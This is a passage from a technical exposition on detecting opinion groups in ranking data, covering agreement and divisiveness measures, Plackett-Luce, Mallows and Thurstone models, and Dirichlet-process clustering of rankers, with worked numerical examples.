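Weighting also becomes less useful as the number of rankers grows. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the lists follow their model, a simple procedure using each entity's average position will almost always find the relevant entities and their correct order once there are enough independent rankers. It can ignore differences in quality because the careless rankers' errors average out. The minority's loss of influence doesn't shrink in the same way, since a ranker's weight depends on the length of the ranker's list and how far that list is from the common scores. With 600 majority rankers and 400 minority rankers, the 12-entity calculation would still reduce the minority's share from 40 percent to 18 percent.

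## Simple checks for a split before fitting a model

A few calculations on the raw lists can reveal many splits before anyone chooses a model or weights the rankers. They are quick even for the larger data sets, since the 13 football experts form only 78 pairs and the 69 orthodontists form only 2,346. But every check misses some splits, and the most familiar checks miss the one in the ten-ranker example, where six rankers submit ABCD and four submit DBCA.

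### Average agreement

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the usual measure of agreement, *Kendall's coefficient of concordance* or W, in 1939. If m rankers order n entities, and R_i is the sum of entity i's positions on all the lists, then

W = 12 Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² / (m² (n³ − n))

where R̄ is the average of the sums. W is 1 if all the lists are identical and 0 if every entity has the same sum.

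In the example, the rank sums are 22 for A, 20 for B, 30 for C and 28 for D, with an average of 25. The squared deviations add up to 9 + 25 + 25 + 9 = 68, so W = 12 × 68 / (100 × 60), or about 0.14. Ten rankers who ordered the entities at random would produce a W of 0.1 on average, and the standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.25. From this result alone, an analyst might conclude that the rankers were guessing.

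W is low because it averages over the camps. It increases with the mean correlation between pairs of rankings, which is 1 within a camp and −0.8 between the camps. The mean over all 45 pairs is 0.04.

The mean Kendall distance has the same problem. In the example, 21 pairs of rankers have identical lists and 24 pairs are at distance 5, so the mean is 120/45, or 2.67. Random lists would have a mean of 3.

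A high W doesn't rule out a second opinion either. If nine rankers submitted ABCD and one submitted DBCA, W would be 0.68, which looks like good agreement. The significance test only checks whether the lists could be random, and lists can be far from random without sharing one ordering.

### The full list of distances

The split becomes obvious if we look at all 45 distances instead of their mean. The table also includes the second population from earlier, which has the same W and mean distance as the first. In that population, two rankers submit each of the rankings ABCD, ADBC, BCAD, BCDA and DABC.

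| Kendall distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of rankers, two camps | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Pairs of rankers, five lists | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

With real rankers, a histogram of the distances would have one hump of short distances and one of long ones. Three camps at equal distances from each other would also produce two humps, so two humps don't necessarily mean two camps.

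The humps can also merge. Suppose each ranker follows their camp's ordering on 80 percent of the pairs of entities, roughly independently. Two rankers from the same camp will then disagree on about 32 percent of pairs. If the camps' orderings are exact opposites, two rankers from different camps will disagree on about 68 percent, and the two humps will be easy to see. If the camps differ on only a fifth of the pairs, rankers from different camps will disagree on about 39 percent, and the histogram will probably have a single hump. Small camps are also hard to see. A camp of five among a hundred rankers affects fewer than 500 of the 4,950 distances between rankers.

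A map uses the same distances but shows which rankers are close to each other. Faliszewski and colleagues draw each ranking as a point and use multidimensional scaling, a standard method, to make distances on the page match the Kendall distances as closely as possible. In their simulations with 1,000 voters and eight candidates, two opposite camps appear as two dots far apart, and random votes show no clear structure.

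Dense spots at opposite ends of a map can still come from a continuous range of opinion. In one simulation, the candidates lie on a line, like room temperatures from cold to hot. Each voter builds a ranking by picking a favourite at random and then repeatedly adding the next candidate to the left or right. About a quarter of the votes match the line's order or its reverse exactly, and the rest lie in between. Deciding whether such data contain separate groups, and who belongs to which, requires a clustering model.

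### What pairwise totals leave out

The two camps and the five lists have the same pairwise totals, meaning the number of rankers who put each entity above each of the others. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero et al., 2026) gives a starker example with two larger populations. In the first, all six orderings of a, b and c are equally common. In the second, half the voters rank them a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair is split 50/50 in both populations, so any measure that depends only on pairwise totals gives the same value for random rankings as for two opposite camps.

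W and the mean distance are both measures of this kind, and so is the *agreement index*. For each pair of entities, it takes the difference between the share of rankers who order the pair one way and the share who order it the other way, ignoring the sign. It then averages these differences over all pairs:

A = average over pairs {x, y} of |2p_xy − 1|

Here p_xy is the share of rankers who put x above y. The index is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if every pair is evenly split. The ten-ranker example has five pairs split 60/40, which contribute 0.2 each, and one unanimous pair, which contributes 1, so the index is 0.33. The population with five lists also gets 0.33.

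A similar index for yes/no ballots can even rise as a population splits into more groups. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) tests it on equal-sized parties whose voters approve only their own candidates. The index was 0 for two parties, 0.33 for three and 0.50 for four. With 60 parties of one voter each it was 0.97, because almost everyone rejects any given candidate, which counts as agreement.

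### Disagreement about a single entity

Two other measures are calculated for one entity at a time. The *rank variance* is the average squared difference between an entity's position on each list and its average position. In the ten-ranker example, A and D have a rank variance of 2.16, and B and C have 0. Random positions from 1 to 4 have a variance of 1.25. The rank variance therefore identifies A and D as the entities in dispute, which W could not do. In the population with five lists, the variance is 1.36 for A and D and 0.80 for B and C.

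*Divisiveness*, which Carlos Navarrete and colleagues proposed, compares the rankers who favour an entity with those who don't. To calculate it for A, we split the rankers into those who put A above B and those who put B above A, and take the difference between A's average positions in the two sets. We do the same with C and D in place of B, and average the three differences. A pair on which everyone agrees counts as 0. In the example, A and D have a divisiveness of 3, the highest possible with four entities, and B and C have 0. Random lists would give 1.67.

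Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare the measures on four populations that rank 15 entities. The populations differ only in where the rankers place one entity, a. The other 14 are in random order.

| Position of entity a | Agreement index | Rank variance of a | Divisiveness of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 18.67 | 5.33 |
| First for half, last for half | 0 | 49 | 14 |
| First for 5%, last for 95% | 0.12 | 9.31 | 14 |
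| First for 19%, last for 19%, eighth for the rest | 0 | 18.67 | 5.33 |

The rank variance detects the even split but misses the 5 percent minority, because the variance there is only half what random positions would produce. Divisiveness detects the minority but is 14 for both populations, so it doesn't indicate the minority's size. It would also be 14 if one ranker in a thousand put item *a* first and everyone else put it last.

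A histogram of a's positions would separate the first population from the last, which neither measure does, and it takes no more work to make. It would be flat for the first population and have a tall peak in the middle for the last.

Ouaguenouni and colleagues also examined these histograms in real elections. They found a two-peaked one for Mark Speakman, a candidate for the New South Wales Legislative Assembly, and several other candidates there came close. However, they used only voters who had ranked every candidate. They suspect that this left out many of Marine Le Pen's supporters in a French survey with 22 candidates. An analyst who drops incomplete rankings could lose most of a camp in the same way.

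### Why these measures need sets of three

Six of the ten rankers put A above B and six put A above D, but pairwise totals don't show whether these are the same six people. In the example with two camps, they are, so every ranker puts A either first or last. In the population with five lists, only four rankers put A above both B and D, and A's positions are more spread out.

The missing number is the share of rankers who put A first among A, B and D, which is 0.6 in one population and 0.4 in the other. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that the rank variance depends on exactly this kind of information:

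Var(a) = Σ_b p_ab (1 − p_ab) + Σ_{b≠c} (p_abc − p_ab p_ac)

Here p_abc is the share of rankers who put a first among a, b and c, and the second sum counts each pair b, c in both orders. For A, the first sum is 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 in both populations. The second is 1.44 with two camps and 0.64 with five lists, which gives the variances of 2.16 and 1.36. Divisiveness also needs sets of three, because it measures where A stands among the rankers who put A above B, and that depends on how those same rankers ordered A and the other entities.

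Sets of three don't capture everything either. For any size k, Ouaguenouni and colleagues construct two populations whose first-choice shares match in every set of up to k entities but differ in some set of k + 1. The polarization index from earlier can't be calculated from these shares, whatever the size of the sets.

### Collecting the right data

Keeping each ranker's whole list avoids these problems. A survey that can't keep whole lists can ask people to choose between two entities and to pick a favourite among three, and store only the totals. Together, the totals for all pairs and all sets of three are enough to calculate the rank variance and divisiveness, but not to group the rankers.

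Ouaguenouni and colleagues calculate how many people each approach needs. Suppose there are ten entities, and we want the first-choice shares in all 120 sets of three to be within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence overall. Their conservative formula requires about 1,900 answers per set. If each person considers only one set, which takes two comparisons, the survey needs about 230,000 people, so this approach suits a large website. If each person ranks all ten, about 1,900 people are enough, but each must make about 22 comparisons, which is more practical with a small panel of willing experts.

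When questions are short, inferring answers that nobody gave can also bias the estimates. Suppose half the voters rank a, c, b and half rank b, c, a, and a survey asks each to compare two entities and then compare the winner with the third. Voters whose favourite is a always reveal that they put a above c, but voters whose favourite is b reveal their view of a and c only if the survey happens to start with that pair. Counting every view that can be deduced therefore puts the share who rank c above a at 25 percent, when the true share is 50 percent.

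Pairwise totals are enough under two special assumptions. One is the Plackett-Luce model, in which each entity has a strength, and a ranker picks first place, then second place and so on with probabilities proportional to the strengths of the entities that remain. The pairwise shares determine the ratios of the strengths, which determine the probability of every list. But a single Plackett-Luce model can't help to check for a split, because it uses the same strengths for all rankers and so assumes that there is only one opinion group. If every pair is split 50/50, for example, the model implies that the lists are random and rules out opposite camps.

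The other assumption is that preferences are *single-peaked*. The entities lie along a line, and each ranker has a favourite and likes entities less the further they are from it in either direction. If the line runs a, b, c, nobody ranks b last. When all three pairs are also split 50/50, nobody can rank b first either, so half the rankers submitted a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Under this assumption, the pairwise totals therefore reveal the camps. But the analyst has to know the order of the entities along the line in advance, which Ouaguenouni and colleagues say is rarely the case.

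### How far to trust divisiveness

Divisiveness can make a lone dissenter look like a major split. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten rankers and six entities. Nine rankers put *b* first and *c* last, and one does the reverse. Five rankers put *a* second and *e* fifth, and the other five do the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, *b* and *c* get a divisiveness of 1, while *a* and *e* get only 0.49.

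Colley and colleagues therefore define a version that multiplies each difference by 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of rankers on one side. This factor is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a nine-to-one split. With it, a and e get 0.41 and b and c get 0.36, so the even split scores highest. Which version to use depends on whether the analyst is looking for any dissent or for large camps. Calculating both seems sensible, since a large gap between them suggests that there are few dissenters.

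*On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (Endriss, 2026) raises more basic problems. One is that a tiny change in the points given for each position can change which entities are most divisive. Suppose four rankers submit abcd, bacd, abdc and badc. With the usual Borda points of 3, 2, 1 and 0, all four entities are equally divisive. If last place earns a tiny fraction of a point instead of 0, a and b become more divisive than c and d, even though Borda's rule would still choose the same winners. This hardly matters for a rough check, because the divisiveness scores barely change, but it matters more for a website that automatically shows users the most divisive proposal.

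Endriss's objection to rank variance is more serious. If two rankers submit abcde and badce, they agree that e is last, so the variance of its rank is 0. Adding 120 rankers, one for each possible ordering of the five entities, favours no entity over any other but gives e the highest variance. The extra lists pull every entity's average position close to the middle, and e's two last places are further from the middle than any other entity's positions in the original two lists. So if many rankers answer at random, an entity can have a high variance because the careful rankers agree that it is the worst.

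Endriss also proves that some reasonable requirements for a measure of divisiveness conflict. Suppose two rankers submit abc and cba. One requirement is that b shouldn't count among the most divisive entities, because it is in the same position on both lists. By symmetry, a and c should both count. But a and b are next to each other on both lists, and a second requirement is that such neighbours get similar treatment, so if a and c are both among the most divisive, b should be too. No measure that treats all rankers alike and all entities alike can always meet both requirements.

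Two further theorems show similar conflicts. One concerns measures that never select an entity if everyone prefers some other entity to it. The other concerns measures based on how much the overall disagreement would fall if everyone put a given entity first. Endriss concludes that measuring divisiveness needs much more research, not that it is hopeless. The theorems are about identifying the most divisive entities, which is harder than detecting that the rankers are split. In the abc and cba example, the two lists are as far apart as possible, so the rankers clearly disagree.

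### Comparing groups known beforehand

When the analyst already suspects where the split is, for example between city and country residents, the simplest check is to compare each entity's average position in the two groups. Colley and colleagues treat this difference as another form of divisiveness. A significance test can show whether it is larger than chance would explain.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) provides such a test. It measures how much the pairwise shares differ between the two groups, then pools the rankings, randomly reassigns them to groups of the original sizes, and repeats the measurement many times. The p-value is the proportion of random reassignments that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The test reassigns whole rankings because the comparisons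 within one person's ranking aren't independent.

Suppose the six rankers who submitted ABCD all live in the city and the other four live in the country. There are 210 ways to choose four rankers out of ten, and only the actual split produces a difference as large as the one observed, so the p-value is about 0.005. The value of W for the same ten lists was not unusual. Rastogi and colleagues applied their test to sushi rankings and found significant differences by age, gender and region.

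Like other methods based on pairwise totals, the test will usually find no difference between a group of two opposite camps and a group that ranks at random, because their pairwise shares are the same. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how central or unusual each ranking is within a population. In its simulations with six entities, the p-values were close to zero when two populations differed in their number of groups or in how much the rankings varied within each group.

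However, a significant result doesn't always mean the groups have different opinions. *Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests for Data with Repeated Observations* (2017) includes simulated groups that share the same ordering but differ in how closely their members follow it. If a test detects this kind of difference, the cause could be carelessness in one group.

All these tests require the analyst to choose the groups without looking at the rankings. If we took ten random lists and separated the rankers who put A above B from those who put B above A, the two groups would disagree completely about A and B, and the p-value would be meaningless. The tests also can only compare groups defined by recorded traits. If the orthodontists disagree about whether bite or straight teeth matter more, comparing them by age or country may show no difference.

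## Choosing a probability model for rankings within a group

Inferring unknown groups requires an assumption about how much rankings vary within a group. Suppose an eleventh ranker joins the ten in the running example and submits BACD. This ranker might share the opinion of the six who submitted ABCD and have swapped A and B by mistake, or might hold a third opinion. Which is more likely depends on how often someone in the ABCD group would make that swap. A model tends to produce extra groups if it gives such swaps too low a probability, and may merge groups that differ if it gives them too high a probability.

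The usual candidates are the Thurstone model with normal noise, the Plackett-Luce model and the Mallows model.

### The Thurstone model with traits

To include measured traits of the entities in the Thurstone model, Li, Yi and Liu split each underlying score μ_i into two parts:

μ_i = α_i + x_i′β

Here x_i lists entity i's traits, and β holds one coefficient per trait, the same for all entities. The term x_i′β is the sum of the traits multiplied by their coefficients, and α_i is the part of the entity's score that the traits don't explain. The rankings alone can't separate the two parts, because changes in the α's can cancel any change in β, so the split depends on the priors. Both α_i and β have normal priors centred on zero, and an analyst who believes the traits matter a lot gives the α's a small variance compared with β. Entities with similar traits then tend to get similar scores unless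 the rankings indicate otherwise.

This lets us join rankings of separate sets of entities. Because the orthodontists ranked each set of twelve patients separately, their lists compare only 594 of the 5,778 possible pairs. As a smaller example, suppose rankers compare A with B and C with D, and rank A above B and C above D. Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B would not change the probability of either ranking, so we can't tell from the lists whether A belongs above C. Suppose we have also measured how straight the teeth are, with values of 3 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D. The patient with the straighter teeth came first in both sets, so the coefficient for straightness is probably positive, which suggests the order A, C, B, D.

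The order across sets is reliable only if the traits capture the relevant differences between the sets. If the organisers had put the hardest cases into one set and none of the eleven dental measurements reflected this, the model couldn't have detected it.

The model also assumes that the noise has the same variance for every entity and is independent between entities. It can handle any partial ranking if the other comparisons are *missing at random*, meaning that whether a comparison is missing does not depend on how the ranker would have made it. The quarterback data probably violate this assumption. Three of the 13 experts left out Brian Hoyer, and they may well have done so because they thought he was bad, since seven of the other ten ranked him last.

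Placing missing players last can be worse, though. Experts 2 and 4 both left out Andy Dalton, whom the other eleven ranked between 14th and 22nd. Putting Dalton at the bottom of both lists would make these two experts seem to share an unusual opinion about him, even though neither ranked him.

The main drawback is computing time, because the program redraws every hidden score in every round. Each round takes 312 draws for the quarterbacks and 7,452 for the orthodontists.

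### The Plackett-Luce model

In the Plackett-Luce model, a ranker picks entities one at a time, with probabilities proportional to their strengths λ. The probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

P(ABCD) = λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B + λ_C + λ_D) × λ_B/(λ_B + λ_C + λ_D) × λ_C/(λ_C + λ_D)

If the strengths of A, B, C and D are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the probability of ABCD is 8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.203. The probability of DBCA is 1/15 × 4/14 × 2/10, or about 0.0038, so someone in this group is about 53 times as likely to submit ABCD as DBCA. The eleventh ranker's BACD has a probability of about 0.129, so it fits the group well.

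With strengths of 100, 10, 1 and 1, the group would agree much more about the top than the bottom. ABCD and ABDC would each have a probability of 0.37, and BACD only 0.04.

Plackett-Luce is also a Thurstone model, but its noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed towards high scores. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* that an ordering of A, C and D has the same probability whether a ranker orders only those three or orders A, B, C and D and then deletes B. The model can therefore use rankings of different subsets directly.

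Top-M lists need a small change to the formula. Johnson and colleagues keep the unlisted entities in the denominators, since the ranker passed them over. If someone considered all four entities and submitted only "A, then B", the probability of that list is 8/15 × 4/7, or 0.30. If they considered only A, B and D, it is 8/13 × 4/5, or 0.49. An analyst therefore needs to know which entities each ranker considered, as well as which ones they listed.

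Leaving the unlisted entities out of the formula can create a false group. Suppose everyone shares the strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D, but some people submit full rankings and others only their top two. D is above A in 11 percent of the full rankings. Among the top-two lists that contain both, D is above A in 33 percent, because D makes a top-two list only when the ranker happens to like it unusually well. If the formula ignores the unlisted entities, the people with short lists will seem to rate D higher than everyone else does.

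The model also fits poorly when one entity could appear anywhere in the ranking. Suppose everyone in a group puts A above B and B above C but has no settled view of where D belongs, so that DABC, ADBC, ABDC and ABCD are equally common. If D is strong enough to come first a quarter of the time, it will very rarely come last. The best single set of strengths gives these lists a geometric mean probability of about 0.14. Two groups, with D about as strong as A in one and about as weak as C in the other, can give every list a probability close to 0.25. With 20 rankers, this makes the data tens of thousands of times more probable, even though the rankers all share one opinion. The Thurstone model has the same weakness because it also gives D a single score.

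Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, raise two other objections. People may not build their lists from the top down, and the model is less sensitive to differences in the lower positions. The second objection matters little for top-M lists, which have no lower positions.

Rankings that contain ties require an extension of the model. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) describes a version in which a ranker can choose several entities for the same place, with an extra parameter for how readily rankers do so.

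Plackett-Luce takes little computation because each listed position requires only one fraction. Johnson and colleagues' program ran about a million rounds on the 39 psychologists' rankings in around five minutes on a single processor thread.

### The Mallows model

PAMA uses a Mallows model for the order of its relevant entities. To model opinion groups, each group gets its own central ordering, and a list's probability depends on its distance from that ordering:

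probability ∝ exp(−α d / n)

Here d is that distance, n is the number of entities, and α sets how closely the group's members follow the centre (it has nothing to do with the α_i above). To turn these values into probabilities, we divide by their sum over all possible orderings. With four entities, the Kendall distance and α/n = 1, the sum is

1 + 3e^(−1) + 5e^(−2) + 6e^(−3) + 5e^(−4) + 3e^(−5) + e^(−6) ≈ 3.19

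| Distance from ABCD | Number of orderings | Probability of each | Share of all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.313 | 31% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.115 | 35% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.042 | 21% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.016 | 9% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0057 | 3% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0021 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.1% |

DBCA is at distance 5 from ABCD, so it is about 148 times less likely. The earlier calculation in which each ranker got each pair right with probability 0.6 also used a Mallows model, with α/n of about 0.41.

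BACD, ACBD and ABDC all have a probability of 0.115, and they would be equally likely under any α. Any two neighbours in the central ordering appear in that order 73 percent of the time, whether they are at the top or the bottom. This describes the football experts poorly, because all 13 put Andrew Luck in the top three but placed Cam Newton anywhere from 8th to 21st. An α that fits the top of these lists would make the ordinary disagreement in the middle look like evidence of several groups.

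Entities of equal quality cause the same problem. Suppose everyone in a group puts A first and B second but is indifferent between C and D, so each person submits ABCD or ABDC at random. The best single Mallows model gives these two lists a geometric mean probability of only 0.24, because it also gives probability to lists that swap A with B or B with C. A mixture of two Mallows groups with almost no variation can give each list a probability close to 0.5, which makes the data from ten rankers more than a thousand times as probable. Plackett-Luce can fit these lists with only one group, by giving C and D equal strengths.

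A distance that penalises errors near the top more heavily can help. *MoPLEx* (2026), which presents a method for finding groups of rankers, includes a Mallows version that uses such a distance. For example, BACD would be at distance 3 from ABCD, ACBD at 2 and ABDC at 1.

Some distances would hide the split in the ten-ranker example. The Cayley distance is the smallest number of exchanges that turns one list into the other. Exchanging A with D turns ABCD into DBCA, and exchanging A with B turns it into BACD. Both lists are therefore at distance 1 from ABCD, and a program using this distance could easily put all ten rankers in one group. The Kendall distance and the *footrule*, which is the total number of places that the entities move, suit this example better. The footrule distance from ABCD is 6 for DBCA and 2 for BACD.

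*Probabilistic Preference Learning with the Mallows Rank Model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that works with any distance that doesn't depend on how the entities are labelled. It accepts top-M lists, pairwise comparisons and lists with missing positions. The program fills in each ranker's missing positions at random, consistent with the preferences the ranker gave, and updates them in every round. This is necessary because the Mallows model, unlike Plackett-Luce, can assign a short list a different probability when it is modelled directly than when it comes from deleting entities from a full list. With α/n = 1, someone who orders all four entities puts A above C 84 percent of the time, but applying the formula to A and C alone would give 73 percent. Entities that nobody ranked can be dropped, since Vitelli and colleagues prove that they don't affect the most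 probable central ordering.

Computing time depends mostly on the distance. The sum over all orderings has a simple formula for the Kendall and Cayley distances but not for the footrule. For the footrule, exact values are available for up to 50 entities, and the program must approximate them beyond that. For 100 entities, an approximation with a million random samples took 12 minutes on a 64-core cluster, but this has to be done only once. In Vitelli and colleagues' simulations with the footrule, fitting a single group took from 24 seconds for 20 rankers and 20 entities to about three and a half minutes for 1,000 rankers and 100 entities.

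### Why more data may not help

More rankers usually make the groups clearer if the model is correct, but can obscure them if it is even slightly wrong. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove this for models that infer the number of groups from the data. If the assumed shape of a group is slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as the data grow, because the model keeps adding groups to correct ever smaller errors of fit. If the analyst sets a maximum number of groups, the posterior typically settles on it.

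The theorem has technical conditions, and its main examples are normal distributions of continuous measurements. It can't apply to rankings in quite the same way, because the number of possible orderings is finite. Four entities have only 24 orderings, so 24 groups could reproduce any pattern of rankings exactly. But twelve entities have 479 million orderings, so an analysis could still produce many false groups. In the example with C and D, the apparent evidence for a second group likewise grew with every added ranker.

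A wrong model for the groups may be a bigger problem than the choice of prior. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) compares how each affects the number of groups found. Dirichlet-process mixtures, which don't fix the number of groups in advance, are known to find too many, but assuming the wrong group shape seemed to inflate the number more. Careful summarising of the results corrected the excess caused by the Dirichlet process but not the excess caused by the wrong shape. Models that ignored correlations between measurements split real clusters into pieces, although the pieces were still reasonably easy to interpret.

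Correlations are likely in rankings too, because a single priority, such as an orthodontist's concern for the bite, can shift the positions of many patients at once. Rankers with a range of slightly different priorities could then appear to hold two or three distinct opinions.

A plain Plackett-Luce mixture can also create false groups from rankers who answer at random, as Johnson and colleagues found in simulations. Their model avoids this by allowing for uninformative rankers, but it may then misclassify a small group with a real opinion as uninformative.

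One remedy is to model each group more flexibly. For continuous data, *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) reports that this often gives a much better estimate of the number of clusters. Mallows mixtures already have some flexibility because each group can have its own α, which allows some groups to be tighter than others.

It also helps to check whether the fitted model could have produced the actual lists. For each ranker, Johnson and colleagues calculate the predicted probability of every possible ordering, and then the share of orderings that are no more probable than the one the ranker submitted. Many low shares suggest that the model fits badly. A computer can list all 362,880 orderings of nine entities, but longer lists require a random sample of orderings.

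### Grouping the entities as well

With hundreds of entities, a separate strength for each one in each group is a lot to estimate. Santi, Friel and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data*, therefore sort the entities into blocks while sorting the rankers into groups. Entities in a block have the same strength within a group of rankers, but that strength can differ between groups. The blocks are the same for every group, which makes the groups easy to compare. Johnson and colleagues' model also lets entities share a strength, but each group of rankers has its own blocks. That seems better if one group sees a difference between two entities and another group doesn't.

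Santi and colleagues applied their block model to 2,617 tumour samples, treating each sample as a ranker that orders genes from most to least active. They used the top 500 of 1,247 genes in each ranking. The block model found 19 groups of samples and 259 blocks of genes, so it needed 4,921 strengths. A Plackett-Luce mixture without blocks found 12 groups and needed 14,964. The block model fitted better, but it took about 11 hours to run instead of five.

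An earlier Mallows analysis of the same cancer data found 16 groups. The groups mostly follow the tissue the tumour came from, so all three analyses seem to detect something real. But the number of groups clearly depends on the model. Three of the 19 groups consist almost entirely of breast cancers, and the number of groups alone doesn't show whether these are distinct subtypes or one group that the model split.

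List length also matters. In one set of simulations, 120 rankers submitted either their top 16 or their top 64 of 160 entities. When the groups were equal in size and differed moderately, the average recovery score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.78 with the shorter lists to 0.99 with the longer ones. These averages exclude runs in which the program gave different answers from different starting points. With weak differences and short lists, it gave consistent answers for only one of 16 data sets.

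### Opinions that leave some pairs open

All the models so far assume that a group's opinion places every entity on a single scale. Li, Nicholls and colleagues allow a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of entities but not others. For example, the partial order "A above B above C, with D anywhere" is consistent with four full rankings. If each has a probability of one quarter, one group is enough to represent the example that a single Plackett-Luce group could not.

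In a test of the model, 46 listeners each made 30 pairwise comparisons among twelve sounds. About 80 percent contradicted themselves at least once by giving circular answers. The partial-order model scored 1,594 on WAIC, a measure of predictive fit for which lower is better. A three-group Plackett-Luce mixture scored 2,047, and a three-group Mallows mixture scored 3,182.

The choice of noise still matters with this model. In the simplest version, a ranker sometimes picks the next entity completely at random. In a weighted version, these random picks favour stronger entities, so large errors are rarer than small ones. Li, Nicholls and colleagues fitted both to the rankings of 111 people in Ghana, who each compared a few of 13 sweet potato varieties. The weighted version found three groups, with 63, 40 and 8 people. The simple version put all 111 people in one group, and so did a third version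 designed for speed. The weighted version fitted best, which is some evidence for the three groups, but not strong evidence, since they disappear with a modest change to the noise.

Partial orders take a lot of computation because the program has to count all the full rankings consistent with each one. Li, Nicholls and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 entities per list. Their faster version can handle 50, but it was less accurate in some tests.

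### Which model for which data

| Data | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of entities, with measured traits | Thurstone with traits | The traits miss a difference between the sets |
| Top-M lists | Plackett-Luce with the unlisted entities in the denominators | Nobody recorded which entities each ranker considered |
| Top-M lists of hundreds of entities | Plackett-Luce with blocks | Short lists and weak differences |
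| Full rankings, with errors about equally likely at the top and bottom | Mallows with Kendall or footrule distance | Entities of equal quality split a group |
| Full rankings with much more agreement at the top | Plackett-Luce or Thurstone | One entity that could end up anywhere |
| Lists with recorded ties | Plackett-Luce with ties | Extra parameters to estimate |
| Short lists from rankers who contradict themselves or have no view on some pairs | Partial orders | Computing time, and sensitivity to the noise |

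No model can make up for rankings that are too short. In *MoPLEx*'s simulations, even 100,000 rankings of two entities each weren't enough to recover the groups, while rankings of up to six entities gave more accurate results. If a survey can ask each person for one longer ranking instead of a single comparison, that will probably help more than a better model.

When two models seem reasonable, it is worth fitting both and comparing the resulting groups. The Ghanaian group of eight, for example, would be more convincing if a Plackett-Luce mixture put the same eight people together.

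## Clustering the rankers into opinion groups

A model of how rankings vary within one group extends to several groups if each group has its own underlying ordering. Estimating these orderings requires knowing which rankers belong to each group, but that membership is itself determined from the orderings. Clustering programs therefore alternate between assigning rankers to groups using the current orderings and updating each group's ordering using its current members.

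### A fixed number of groups

A *finite mixture* assumes a fixed number of groups, K. Group k contains a share π_k of the population, and its members submit a given list with probability f_k(list). The probability that a ranker from an unknown group submits the list is

P(list) = π_1 f_1(list) + π_2 f_2(list) + … + π_K f_K(list)

The probability that the ranker belongs to group k, given the list, is π_k f_k(list) divided by this sum. Suppose 60 percent of the population varies around ABCD and 40 percent around DBCA, following the Mallows model with α/n = 1. A ranker who submits DBCA has a membership weight of 0.6 × 0.0021 for the first group and 0.4 × 0.313 for the second, so the second group has a probability of 99 percent. A ranker who submits BADC is harder to place, because that list is at distance 2 from ABCD and 3 from DBCA. The first group then has a probability of 80 percent and the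 second 20 percent.

In practice, the shares and orderings are unknown too. Gormley and Murphy, in *Clustering ranked preference data using sociodemographic covariates*, estimate them for a Plackett-Luce mixture with the *EM algorithm*. Starting from a guess, the algorithm calculates each ranker's membership probabilities, then chooses the shares and strengths that fit best when each ranker counts towards each group in proportion to those probabilities. Repeating these steps never worsens the fit, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so it is sensible to try several starting points. Vitelli and colleagues' Mallows method can also fit a finite mixture, using MCMC. With either method, the analyst has to choose K in advance or fit the model with several values of K and compare the results.

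### Letting the number of groups vary

A *Dirichlet-process mixture*, which leaves the number of groups open, can be derived from a finite mixture with C possible groups, many of which may be empty. Suppose the prior treats the C groups alike, with a total prior weight of γ divided equally among them. If we already know the groups of the other m − 1 rankers, the prior probability that the last ranker joins a group with N_k members is

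(N_k + γ/C) / (m − 1 + γ)

As C grows, the extra γ/C for each occupied group shrinks to nothing. There are more and more empty groups, though, and their combined weight approaches γ. In the limit, the ranker

- joins an existing group with probability N_k / (m − 1 + γ)
- starts a new group with probability γ / (m − 1 + γ)

The number γ is the *concentration parameter*. If γ is 1 and the other nine rankers form groups of six and three, the last ranker has a 60 percent prior chance of joining the six, a 30 percent chance of joining the three and a 10 percent chance of starting a new group.

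The rule adds rankers one at a time, but their order makes no difference because the probability of any particular division into groups depends only on the group sizes. A program can therefore take out any ranker and treat that person as the last to arrive.

The prior favours a few large groups. With γ = 1, the expected number of groups is about 2.9 for ten rankers and 7.5 for a thousand, since new groups become rarer as the existing ones grow. Any two rankers belong to the same group with prior probability 1/(1 + γ), which is one half for γ = 1 and about 98 percent for γ = 0.025. An analyst should know this probability before looking at the results, because the estimates for rankers who have supplied very little information will stay close to it.

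### How BARCM assigns the rankers

BARCM combines this prior with the Thurstone model. Each group has its own set of underlying scores μ, and every ranker's noise has a variance of 1. Ignoring the rescaling that speeds up the program, Li and colleagues' MCMC method repeats these steps:

1. Remove one ranker from their group. If the group is now empty, delete it.
2. For each remaining group, multiply its number of members by how well it predicts the ranker's hidden scores. For a new group, multiply γ by how well the prior predicts them.
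3. Divide these products by their total to get probabilities, and draw the ranker's new group.
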